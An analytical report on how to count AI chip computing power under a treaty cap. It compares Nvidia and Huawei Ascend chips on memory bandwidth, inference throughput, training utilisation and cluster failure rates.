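Llama 2 7B, a small model, illustrates the difference. Its roughly 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Producing one token requires a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, or 14 billion operations, so the intensity is one operation per byte. An H100 needs at least 4.2 milliseconds to read the 14 gigabytes, according to calwoo's *Memory-Bound Inference*. This limits the chip to about 240 tokens per second, which uses only 0.3% of its peak computing speed. Processing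 a 2,000-token prompt, by contrast, has an intensity of about 2,000 operations per byte and would take 28 milliseconds at full speed.

### Why an H20 can beat an H100

Nvidia's H20 has 15% of the H100's peak speed but 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 19% more than the H100. For the same model, the bound gives these minimum times:

| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 2,000-token prompt | 0.03 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
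| Write a 500-token answer | 2.09 seconds | 1.75 seconds |
| Total | 2.12 seconds | 1.94 seconds |

The H20 takes nearly seven times as long to process the prompt but still finishes first, because it generates the answer faster and that step takes most of the time. On these assumptions, it finishes first if the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer.

However, commercial services usually process many users' answers in a batch. Each reading of the parameters serves the whole batch, so the intensity rises with batch size. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 simultaneous answers. With more than about 44, the H100 produces more tokens per second, and with 295 or more it produces nearly seven times as many. Long conversations shift the advantage back towards the H20, because the chip also has to read each user's stored results from all the earlier tokens, known as the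 KV cache, and a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount it reads per user.

The H20 also has more memory, with 96 gigabytes against the H100's 80. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needs 671 gigabytes to store them at 8 bits each. Eight H20s can hold it because they have 768 gigabytes in total, but eight H100s have only 640. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), which describes adapting R1 to H20s, reports that existing software still left the chip idle at times because it didn't fully overlap memory transfers with calculation. So an H20 doesn't automatically reach the bound either.

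The 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's count equal 224,000 H100s in peak arithmetic speed but 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth. The lower figure is reasonable for a cap meant to restrict large training runs, because training processes many tokens at once and depends heavily on arithmetic. But it could greatly understate how many answers the chips can produce.

### Two versions of the Ascend 950

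Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die, and each counts as about 0.51 H100-equivalents, but their memory differs. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, while the 950DT has 144 gigabytes and 4 TB/s. The two should be about equally fast at reading long prompts, but the 950DT could be up to 2.5 times as fast at decoding when memory bandwidth is the limit.

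According to Epoch AI, Huawei saved its scarce fast memory for the 950DT and put slower memory in the 950PR. The 950PR is intended for prefill (processing prompts), where lower bandwidth matters least. A data centre could use the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode (generating responses). Counting the two chips as equal would then be fair for prefill but not for decode.

Counting the two chips equally still distorts a national total. Epoch AI expects 750,000 950PRs and 320,000 950DTs in 2026. The 950PRs would use 2.3 times as much of a cap, yet the 950DTs would have slightly more total bandwidth if they all ran at 4 TB/s. However, Epoch AI expects 240,000 of the 950DTs to be a version with only 96 gigabytes of memory, which could also have less bandwidth.

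Chips sold under the same name also differ. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports many variants of the 950PR and 950DT, with different numbers of active cores, amounts of memory and cache sizes. Huawei sorts its compute dies and memory by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute. A peak-based cap would therefore count a 950PR and a 950DT alike only if they had the same number of active cores and the same clock speed. These variants may be why published peaks differ. Epoch AI gives the 950 about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but a Chinese commentary from December 2026, TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, gives 804 trillion for the 950DT. Using the TMTPost figure would lower the 950DT's factor from 0.51 to 0.41.

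Inspectors could find some of these differences without opening the chip. Shan and Patel ran increasing numbers of small memory-reading tasks in parallel on a 950PR. The time rose only from 134 to 182 nanoseconds as the number of tasks grew to 56, then jumped to 391 at 64 tasks. The jump suggests that the chip had 56 active vector cores and that the extra tasks had to wait for a free core. Similar timing tests could measure bandwidth.

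### How the bound compares with measurements

DeepSeek has published graphs of one of its models running on the Ascend 950DT and on Nvidia's B200, and TMTPost's commentator read the values off them. The 950DT has 18% of the B200's peak speed at 8 bits and half its bandwidth. If arithmetic fully limited both chips during prefill, the Huawei chip would work at 18% of the B200's speed. It actually reached about 37%. In decode, the result depended on how many answers each chip was producing at once:

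| Answers at once, per chip | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The Huawei chip's share falls as the batch grows, as the bound suggests, but the bound doesn't predict the shares themselves. In a batch of eight answers, the 950DT did much better than its bandwidth would imply, so the B200 must have been running well below its own limits. Delays in scheduling and communication matter more when both chips are lightly loaded.

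The commentator estimates that DeepSeek's ordinary service handles around 64 answers per chip, because that part of the graph roughly matches the speed at which DeepSeek says users receive text. DeepSeek has not published the number. If the estimate is right, Huawei's 950DT uses 18% as much of a peak-based allowance as a B200 and writes 47% as many tokens, so a company could get about 2.6 times as much decoding from each unit of its allowance by choosing the 950DT. By contrast, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found that the 910C performs worse against an H100 than expected from its peak. Applying one correction to all domestic chips or to all workloads is therefore risky.

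### Linking many weaker chips

Large models run on groups of chips, so the connections between chips also affect how much work each chip does. Within a group of eight, an H100 can send data to its neighbours at 450 gigabytes per second. Beyond the group, the rate drops to 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second. A larger group keeps more of the traffic on the fast links.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack. The Nvidia rack in the table has B200s, and the power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates from 2025.

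| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| H100-equivalents | 296 | 180 | 1.6 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | About 560 kilowatts | About 145 kilowatts | 3.9 |

The Huawei system is more powerful as a whole but uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per H100-equivalent. A cap on electricity would therefore penalise it, while a cap on operations would not account for the difference in electricity use.

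In DeepSeek's tests, output per chip was higher with 64 chips than with eight at every point on the company's graph, according to TMTPost. The model divides most of its parameters into "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. Sharing the experts among 64 chips helps because each chip stores fewer of them and uses each one for more tokens after reading it from memory. Once memory bandwidth stops being the constraint, spreading the experts further only adds communication.

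Huawei plans much larger systems, called "SuperPoDs", with 8,192 chips each. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) points out that full-speed links between thousands of chips would be impractical, so Huawei gives nearby chips more bandwidth than distant ones. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can reach any other at full speed. The number of chips in a system is therefore a poor guide to how well they work together.

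A cap could count a CloudMatrix as the sum of its chips or rate the performance of the whole system. Adding up the chips gives 296 H100-equivalents for 384 Ascend 910Cs, whether they form one CloudMatrix or sit in 48 unconnected servers, so it ignores a real advantage of connecting them. If the cap rated the whole system, the owner could lower the count by unplugging cables before an inspection, then restore the performance by reconnecting them. Counting chips is the safer basis for a national total because processors are harder to hide or replace than cables. The connections matter more for a rule about which clusters need monitoring, and a register could record them for that purpose.

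### An index for inference

In November 2026, Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index, which measures inference separately from peak speed. According to *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) supports the index on the grounds that inference performance can improve much more than raw speed does.

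The index's first results support this. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that worldwide capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose by about 77%. If a country under a fixed cap on peak speed got the same gain from newer chips, replacing its old chips would raise its inference capacity by 77% without using any more of its allowance.

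The speed bound gives a much simpler measure that anyone can calculate. The next table divides each chip's bound by the H100's at three intensities, for a model stored at 8 bits. It leaves out connections between chips and assumes that the 910C calculates at 16 bits.

| Chip | 10 operations per byte | 300 operations per byte | 1,000 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1.19 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
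| Ascend 910C | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.27 |

The B300's factor barely changes across the table, because its ratio of operations to bandwidth is close to the H100's, while the H20's factor changes eightfold. Negotiators could agree on every specification and still disagree about which column to use. China would gain from using the right-hand column, where most of its chips have their lowest factors.

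Any measure based on a workload has this weakness. Chipmakers already choose favourable workloads for publicity. DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) reports that the Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX released tests in which its new Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected inference tasks. Even with the model fixed, the set-up has to change with the work. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) uses separate configurations for short prompts, long conversations and large numbers of users because they strain a system in different ways. A treaty index would need a fixed set of tasks and rules on who tunes the software.

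### Counting tokens

A usage cap could count the tokens a service processes instead of its hardware. Companies already keep such counts. DeepSeek handles 155 trillion tokens a day, according to TMTPost. A token count would measure useful output directly, and a company that used its chips inefficiently would no longer lose part of its allowance.

Tokens don't all require the same amount of computing. A model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, needs about ten times as many operations per token as Llama 2 7B. A cap on tokens would therefore favour large models, which are often more capable. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same document can produce different counts.

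Caching also makes it harder to count tokens against a cap. DeepSeek's average request contains about 98,000 input tokens, but TMTPost's commentator infers that the system has already processed most of them and only retrieves the stored results. Counting those tokens in full would greatly overstate the computing involved, while excluding them would require inspectors to check which tokens were cached. DeepSeek's tests also used a technique that drafts several tokens ahead and discards those the main model rejects, which uses computing power on tokens that never reach the user.

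Converting tokens to operations would require specifying the model, the length of the conversation and how to treat cached tokens. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes tokens per second per chip as a snapshot for a particular model, scale and platform, so the conversion would also go out of date. Like other measures of use, a token count would depend on a company's logs, and the company could keep a second set. Token counts would also miss most training, since training produces no answers for users. They are better suited to dividing inference work among cooperative users than to checking total compute between rival governments.

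### What a cap on operations would reward

A cap on peak speed gives companies a reason to buy chips with plenty of memory and low peak speed. An allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents would permit 1,000 H100s, with total memory bandwidth of 3,350 TB/s, or about 6,690 H20s, with 26,700 TB/s. The H20 fleet would be much more expensive to buy and house, but it could produce up to eight times as many tokens when decoding.

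This incentive led to the H20, which Nvidia designed for China when US rules restricted a chip's computing performance but not its memory bandwidth. Under a cap, Huawei could do the same by shrinking the compute die and keeping the fast memory.

China couldn't take full advantage of this yet, because high-bandwidth memory is the part it lacks most. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in operations per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times. If a cap on operations applied to both countries, Huawei's designs would therefore get more memory per unit of allowance than Nvidia's, and this advantage would grow.

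One remedy is to compare a chip's peak speed and memory bandwidth with the H100's and count the higher ratio. The H20 would then count as 1.19 H100-equivalents instead of 0.15, and an allowance of 1,000 would permit only about 840 H20s. Laboratories can test memory bandwidth, so this rule would be easier to verify than an inference index or a token count. China would probably resist it, because recounting the H20s alone would raise ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power inside China from 1.82 million H100-equivalents to about 3.4 million.

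Separate limits on total operations and total bandwidth would avoid converting such different chips into a single unit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already takes a similar approach to individual clusters, setting separate thresholds for operations and memory capacity. Under two national limits, a country could use 950PRs to process prompts and H20s to generate answers, and each chip would count mainly against the limit that matches its strength. The agreement would need two totals and two sets of allowances, and a user could run out of one allowance while much of the other remained unused.

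## How much of the peak domestic chips deliver

Real workloads seldom run as fast as a chip's arithmetic and memory would allow. On Huawei's Ascend chips, published utilisation ranges from under 1% to just over 52% of peak, depending on the model and on how much work the team put into its software. Epoch AI expects the chips to perform worse in practice than their H100-equivalent figures. A negotiator could cite that view to argue for lower conversion factors.

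### How to calculate utilisation

For training, the usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak operations that goes into arithmetic the model requires. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the standard approximation. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, as in inference. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

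MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × peak speed × seconds)

For models divided into experts, known as mixtures of experts (MoE), the formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token.

*Mecellem Models* (2026) gives enough detail to check the formula on Nvidia chips. A model with 1.7 billion parameters processed 7.35 million tokens per second on 400 H100s:

(6 × 1.7 × 10^9 × 7.35 × 10^6) ÷ (400 × 989 × 10^12) = 19%

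The reported medians are between 20% and 21%. The difference probably comes mostly from attention, in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. The rule of six leaves out attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. For a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens, the fuller formula in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives 57.9 billion operations per token, 22% of them for attention.

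MFU also excludes repeated operations. Chips that are short of memory often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and a usage cap would have to specify whether those repeated calculations count.

### A worked example

Huawei's Pangu team described one of the largest early runs on Chinese chips in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). The model has 135 billion parameters, all active for every token, and the team trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens. The training took about:

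6 × 135 × 10^9 × 13.2 × 10^12 = 1.07 × 10^25 operations

The team used 8,192 Ascend NPUs (neural processing units, Huawei's term for its accelerators) with 64 gigabytes of memory each, which fits the Ascend 910B. It reports an MFU of just over 52%. If each chip has a peak of 376 trillion operations per second and the whole run kept up that rate, the training time was:

1.07 × 10^25 ÷ (8,192 × 376 × 10^12 × 0.52) = 6.7 million seconds, or 77 days

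Before its last round of tuning, the team had reached only about 43% utilisation, at which the same run would take 93 days. Poor utilisation makes a run slower but doesn't change its count under a usage cap. This run would count as 1.07 × 10^25 operations in both cases, about ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The peak speed is the least certain number in this calculation. Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). That paper uses 376 trillion operations per second but notes an outside estimate of 400 trillion. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) uses about 353 trillion per chip for Huawei's Atlas 900 A3, a newer system.

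The 353 trillion figure appears to cover only the chip's matrix units. Each unit multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices per cycle, which takes 8,192 operations, so 24 units running at 1.8 billion cycles per second perform 354 trillion operations per second. Including the vector units raises the total to 376 trillion. A run that reached 52% of the lowest figure would reach 49% of the middle one and 46% of the highest.

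Teams also count operations differently. The formula in *Format-Aware Fusion* counts attention between every pair of tokens, while *HyperParallel-FSDP* counts only the pairs a language model uses, in which a token attends to itself or an earlier one. Counting only those pairs halves the attention term, and would lower the reported MFU in the 8-billion-parameter example by about 11%. *ForgeTrain* (2026) recalculated the operations for its own Ascend runs, but could not confirm that MindSpeed, the Ascend training software it compared them with, uses the same count.

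### Reported runs on domestic chips

Huawei gives absolute figures for Pangu Ultra and for a larger MoE model described in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). *TurboGR* (2026) gives them for small models that recommend content to users. The food-delivery company Meituan and the state operator China Telecom have mostly publicised relative gains.

| Chips | Model | Utilisation or gain | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
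| 8,192 Ascend NPUs | Pangu Ultra, 135 billion parameters | 43%, later 52% | Huawei, April 2025 |
| About 4,000, later 6,000 Ascend NPUs | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | 18.9%, later 30.0% | Huawei, May 2025 |
| Ascend 910B1 | Recommendation models, 0.17 million to 202 million | 0.43% to 39% | *TurboGR*, May 2026 |
| Over 50,000 domestic accelerators | LongCat-2.0, 1.6 trillion | 1.5 times the initial utilisation | Meituan, 2026 |
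| 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Xing4.1-Preview, 285 billion | 15% to 30% more throughput | China Telecom, November 2026 |

The two measurements for Pangu Ultra MoE are consistent. The cluster's output rose 2.4-fold, from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, with about 1.5 times as many chips. Each chip therefore processed about 1.6 times as many tokens per second, which matches the rise in utilisation. Soon afterwards, Huawei reported in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) that further tuning had raised a smaller model's utilisation by another 35% in relative terms.

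*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes the training run by China Telecom's laboratory. Changes to the training system produced the 15% to 30% gain, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. A separate change to the model's shape added about 10%.

The laboratory's published step times allow a rough estimate of absolute utilisation. In a test on 1,024 NPUs, one training step covered 16 texts of 262,144 tokens each and took 31.8 seconds. With 17 billion active parameters, the rule of six gives 13 trillion operations per second per NPU, or about 4% of a 353 trillion peak. This estimate omits attention, which dominates the work on texts this long. Adding the guide's standard attention term raises the result to 25%, which is probably too high because the model skips most comparisons between distant tokens. The true figure is probably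 between 4% and 25%.

The number of chips used in the full run is also unclear. *HyperParallel-FSDP* uses a per-chip peak that is roughly half the 910C's peak of about 760 trillion operations per second, so Huawei's training software seems to count each of the 910C's two logic dies as a chip. If China Telecom counts the same way, its 8,192 "cards" are 4,096 complete 910Cs, or about 3,150 H100-equivalents instead of 6,300. An inspector comparing a company's logs with a hardware register would need to know whether the logs count dies or complete chips.

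Meituan's run was larger but is harder to assess. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that it used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, and The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that Meituan did not name the chips' maker. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports the 1.5-fold gain in utilisation and says observers widely infer that the chips are of the 910C's class. That gain could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 30% to 45%.

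Other companies are also training on domestic chips, but even less detail about their runs is public. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026) reports, citing the state-run Global Times, that ByteDance has finished pretraining its Seed-OSS model on Chinese chips, but it does not name the chip or give the utilisation. Alibaba's Qwen team is training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip designer, according to a November headline linked from 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image generator on 224 Hygon K100 chips, after substantial software work with engineers from the supplier, Sugon.

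Pretraining a large model from scratch is a harder test than adapting a finished one. xyzlabs points out that many earlier milestones on domestic chips involved further training of existing models. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, covers further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend chips.

Small or irregular workloads can leave most of an Ascend chip idle. In *TurboGR*'s tests, a recommendation model with 170,000 parameters reached only 0.43% of peak, while one with 202 million reached 39%. In *AcOrch*, Chen, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the links in a social network on a 910B. With Huawei's standard software, the chip's matrix units were only 7.4% utilised, because ordinary processors were still preparing the data. Moving that preparation onto the chip raised the figure to 17.7%. The *AcOrch* percentages cover only the matrix units, so they are not directly comparable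 with MFU.

DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100 in inference. That finding dates from early 2025, before most of the runs described here and before the Ascend 950.

### Utilisation on Nvidia chips

Nvidia chips also deliver well below their peak. On H100s, *Mecellem Models* reports about 20% of peak for its smaller model and 19% for its 4-billion-parameter model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on B300s once the run was steady, and 18% when the average includes the slow steps after restarts. Larger and better-tuned runs do better. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%.

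By this measure, Pangu Ultra's 52% is higher than any of these Nvidia runs, and Pangu Ultra MoE's 30% is in the middle. This doesn't show that Ascend chips are easier to use, because Huawei was working with its own hardware and could assign its own engineers to the problem, while most Nvidia customers rely on general-purpose software. The models also differ in size and design, which can change utilisation as much as the choice of chip.

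A slower chip is also easier to keep busy, because it needs less data per second. A B300 running at 21% of its peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second performs about 470 trillion useful operations per second, while a 910B at 52% of its 376 trillion peak performs about 196 trillion. The B300 has six times the peak speed but does only 2.4 times as much useful work in this comparison. Comparing two well-tuned runs of the same model would be more informative, but companies rarely train a large model twice.

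### Why chips fall short of their peak

Some of the shortfall on domestic chips comes from immature software. Developers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, a mature set of tools, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less developed. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of two services running on Ascend chips, lists missing operations, numerical faults and immature tools for optimising whole programs.

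Such faults can be hard to notice. China Telecom's team said a trillion-parameter model once showed a lower training error than its 285-billion-parameter model but scored worse on tests. According to 量子位, the team traced the problem to small numerical differences between its training and inference software, then aligned the two, layer by layer. Utilisation figures don't capture this kind of problem, since a chip can be fully used while its results are slightly wrong.

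These weaknesses should fade as more developers use the chips and report faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies could help Huawei as leading American ones helped Nvidia, by pushing its chips to their limits and exposing bottlenecks. Export controls give them more reason to do so. Some of the work also carries over to other makers' chips. 정 reports that FlagOS, a software system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 chips from 21 makers.

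Engineers can improve kernels, the short programs that perform individual operations on a chip, more quickly. They often fuse several steps into one kernel so that the chip doesn't write intermediate results to memory and read them back. In *cmHC* (2026), a fused kernel on a 910C server ran 4.25 to 4.85 times as fast in the forward pass as the same calculation assembled from standard parts. With a speedup of that size, a step that took 5% of the training time would take about 1%, making the whole run about 4% shorter. Pangu Ultra's rise from 43% to 52% came mainly from many improvements of this kind. The paper calls this a 9% relative improvement, but it is 9 percentage points, or about 21%. New model designs often need new kernels, so this gap can reopen on chips with fewer programmers.

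Waiting and communication cause losses on every make of chip. A model too large for one chip can be split by layers into stages, with each group of chips passing its results to the next. The later groups have nothing to do at the start of a batch, and the earlier groups have nothing to do at the end. With p stages and m small batches, the idle share is:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

Pangu Ultra used eight stages and, in its main phase, 16 small batches, which would have left its chips idle 30% of the time (7 ÷ 23). The team cut this to 6.8% (7 ÷ 103) by dividing each group's layers into six smaller pieces, a scheduling technique that Nvidia users also apply.

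China Telecom removed the stages. With four stages and eight small batches, chips were idle 27% of the time, so eliminating that idle time could have cut a 36.4-second step to about 26.5 seconds. The measured time was 31.8 seconds, probably because the new arrangement requires more communication between chips. Better scheduling can overlap some of that communication with calculation, but the speed of the links still limits the result.

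Losses also tend to grow with cluster size. China Telecom's engineers reserved processor cores for the tasks that feed the accelerators, because a delay on one server can hold up all the others. This raised throughput by 1% to 2% on 512 accelerators and by 5% to 10% on 8,192. A benchmark on a few chips would not show most of this effect.

Designing a model around the chip can also help. *TeleChat to Xing4* reports that the 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at vector operations and at moving data to and from memory. China Telecom therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which gave the chip larger matrices to multiply and fewer small steps. Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs before choosing one for Pangu Ultra MoE. In those simulations, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66.

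Gains from model design don't help a customer who has to run somebody else's model, perhaps one designed for Nvidia chips. They also don't remove hardware limits such as the 910C's memory bandwidth, which programmers can work around but can't increase through software.

### Should a domestic chip count for less?

The case for a discount is that a cap should limit useful computing power, and a conversion factor based on peak speed overstates what domestic chips provide. The adjustment would be:

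adjusted factor = peak factor × (domestic chip's utilisation ÷ H100's utilisation)

If a 910C reached 30% of its peak on a workload where an H100 reached 40% of its own, the 910C's factor would fall from 0.77 to 0.58, close to DeepSeek's 60%.

But the result depends heavily on which runs the negotiators choose. Using Pangu Ultra's 52% and Llama's 43% would raise the domestic chip's factor by about a fifth. Even among runs on Chinese chips, Huawei's dense and MoE models differ by a factor of 1.7. A discount for domestic chips would also lower the factor for the newer Ascend 950DT, although DeepSeek's inference tests suggest it should be higher.

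Any discount could also be out of date within months. China Telecom's team said that its 910Cs started at 60% of the performance of Nvidia chips with equal computing power, and that tuning raised training efficiency to 93%, 量子位 reports. The article doesn't give an exact baseline for the 93%. If both figures use the same comparison, tuning alone would have raised the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count from about 300,000 to 464,000 adjusted H100-equivalents.

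The 93% figure may be optimistic. Going from 60% to 93% requires a 55% gain, while the published gains from the training system and the model's shape combine to at most 43% (1.30 × 1.10). Other tuning could account for the rest, but the 93% figure comes from a promotional livestream that the article's publisher co-hosted.

Makers' reports have a similar bias. Huawei wants to sell chips, so it has reason to publish its best runs and keep quiet about failures such as DeepSeek's. Even an honest report may give the utilisation for a steady stretch and leave out the slow steps around it, as the gap between 21% and 18% in *Beam Model Technical Report* shows. A cap with a utilisation discount would reverse the incentive, because China could lower its count by showing inspectors poor results.

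Negotiators could limit this manipulation by using the highest utilisation anyone has demonstrated on each chip. That would at least measure what a skilled user can do, which is what a rival government worries about. But China would have reason to hide its best results, and its engineers might stop publishing papers as detailed as Huawei's. The factor would still depend on the model, since no single workload achieves the highest utilisation on every chip.

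Peak speed is therefore the better basis for the external count, even though it overstates what many Chinese users get from their chips today. But a government dividing the cap among Chinese users could compensate a hospital or university for poor software without changing the national total.

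## Failures, lost time and spare chips

Utilisation measures how hard a cluster works while it is running, but large clusters often stop. Availability is the share of time in which a cluster does useful work and is not failed, restarting or repeating lost work. A user's output depends on both:

delivered operations = peak performance × utilisation × availability × time

A cluster with 40% utilisation and 90% availability delivers 36% of its peak.

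### Why larger clusters stop more often

In most large training runs the chips exchange results at every step, so one failure stops all of them. If chips fail independently and at a constant rate, then:

time between interruptions = average time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 Nvidia chips. With eight chips to a server, that is one interruption per chip about every 83,500 hours, or 9.5 years.

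To avoid starting again from nothing, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. A failure then destroys only the work since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between saves. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but adds pauses. The total loss is smallest at roughly this interval:

interval = √(2 × pause for each save × time between interruptions)

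The table applies Meta's failure rate to three cluster sizes. It assumes that each save pauses the cluster for 30 seconds and each restart takes 15 minutes.

| | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between interruptions | 83 hours | 8.3 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Best interval between saves | 71 minutes | 22 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time lost to saving | 0.7% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
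| Time lost to repeated work | 0.7% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Time lost to restarts | 0.3% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| Availability | 98.3% | 92.5% | 75.0% |

On these assumptions, 50,000 chips do only 38 times as much work as 1,000. If the largest cluster saved once an hour instead, it would lose about 46% of its time.

Meta does better than this. Its 32,000-chip job was available 95% to 97% of the time, so it lost at most about eight minutes per interruption. At 100,000 chips, however, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes, when there would be one every 50 if failures rose in proportion to the number of chips. The larger cluster spans several buildings, and its extra network equipment may account for some of the difference. With restarts of up to 10 minutes, availability fell to 44%. The team then changed its software so that only the group of chips containing the failure restarts while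 the others continue, which raised availability to 80% on the same hardware.

Rebuilding the connections between chips takes up much of the time in a restart. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which this took 1,000 seconds on 2,048 chips. Meta's customised software did it in 17 seconds on about 16,000 chips.

Failures are not fully independent. In Meta's job, numerical errors on seven servers caused 37 interruptions. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. The BlueLM team excluded such machines before large runs and cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by dealing with recurring faults.

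Weaker chips lose more time to failures even if each one is as reliable as an H100, because a user needs more of them. Matching the peak speed of 10,000 H100s takes about 29,400 Ascend 910Bs. On the table's assumptions, the Ascend cluster would stop every 2.8 hours and be available 83.5% of the time, so it would do about 10% less work than the H100s at equal utilisation.

Failures usually disrupt inference less than training, because a service can divide its chips into smaller groups. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) says that one failed chip may still leave all the others in its group idle. Huawei's engineers first restarted the whole service after a failure, then developed ways to remove only the failed part, though some users' requests are lost in the process.

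### How failure rates change as hardware matures

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours. That is nearly four per 1,000 servers per day, so the 2026 rate is about 40% lower.

Newer chips may fail more often at first. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200s, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day, though 17 failures are too few to give a precise rate.

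*SIGMA* (2025) may be the closest published parallel to a young domestic platform. In it, Microsoft researchers describe training on new accelerators that they don't name. A cluster of more than 1,600 chips had 5.52 disruptions a day at first. With eight chips to a server, that is about 12 times Meta's 2026 rate. Within months, the team had cut average job recovery time from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes, and a job on 2,048 chips ran for more than 79 hours without interruption. A conversion factor that included availability would therefore need frequent revision.

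### What is known about domestic clusters

No independent measurement of how often Chinese AI chips fail appears to be public. The available figures come from the companies that make the chips or run the clusters.

Huawei (2026) says its MindOps management system raises cluster availability from an "industry average" of 90% to 99.9%, but gives no measurements. At Meta's failure rate, a 10,000-chip job could lose no more than 30 seconds per interruption and still reach 99.9%. China Telecom's cloud service, Ctyun, claims to resume training within 15 minutes after five kinds of fault on a domestic cluster of about 10,000 chips. At the same failure rate, losing 15 minutes per interruption would limit availability to about 97%. Huawei may be measuring something else, such as the share of time that servers are working.

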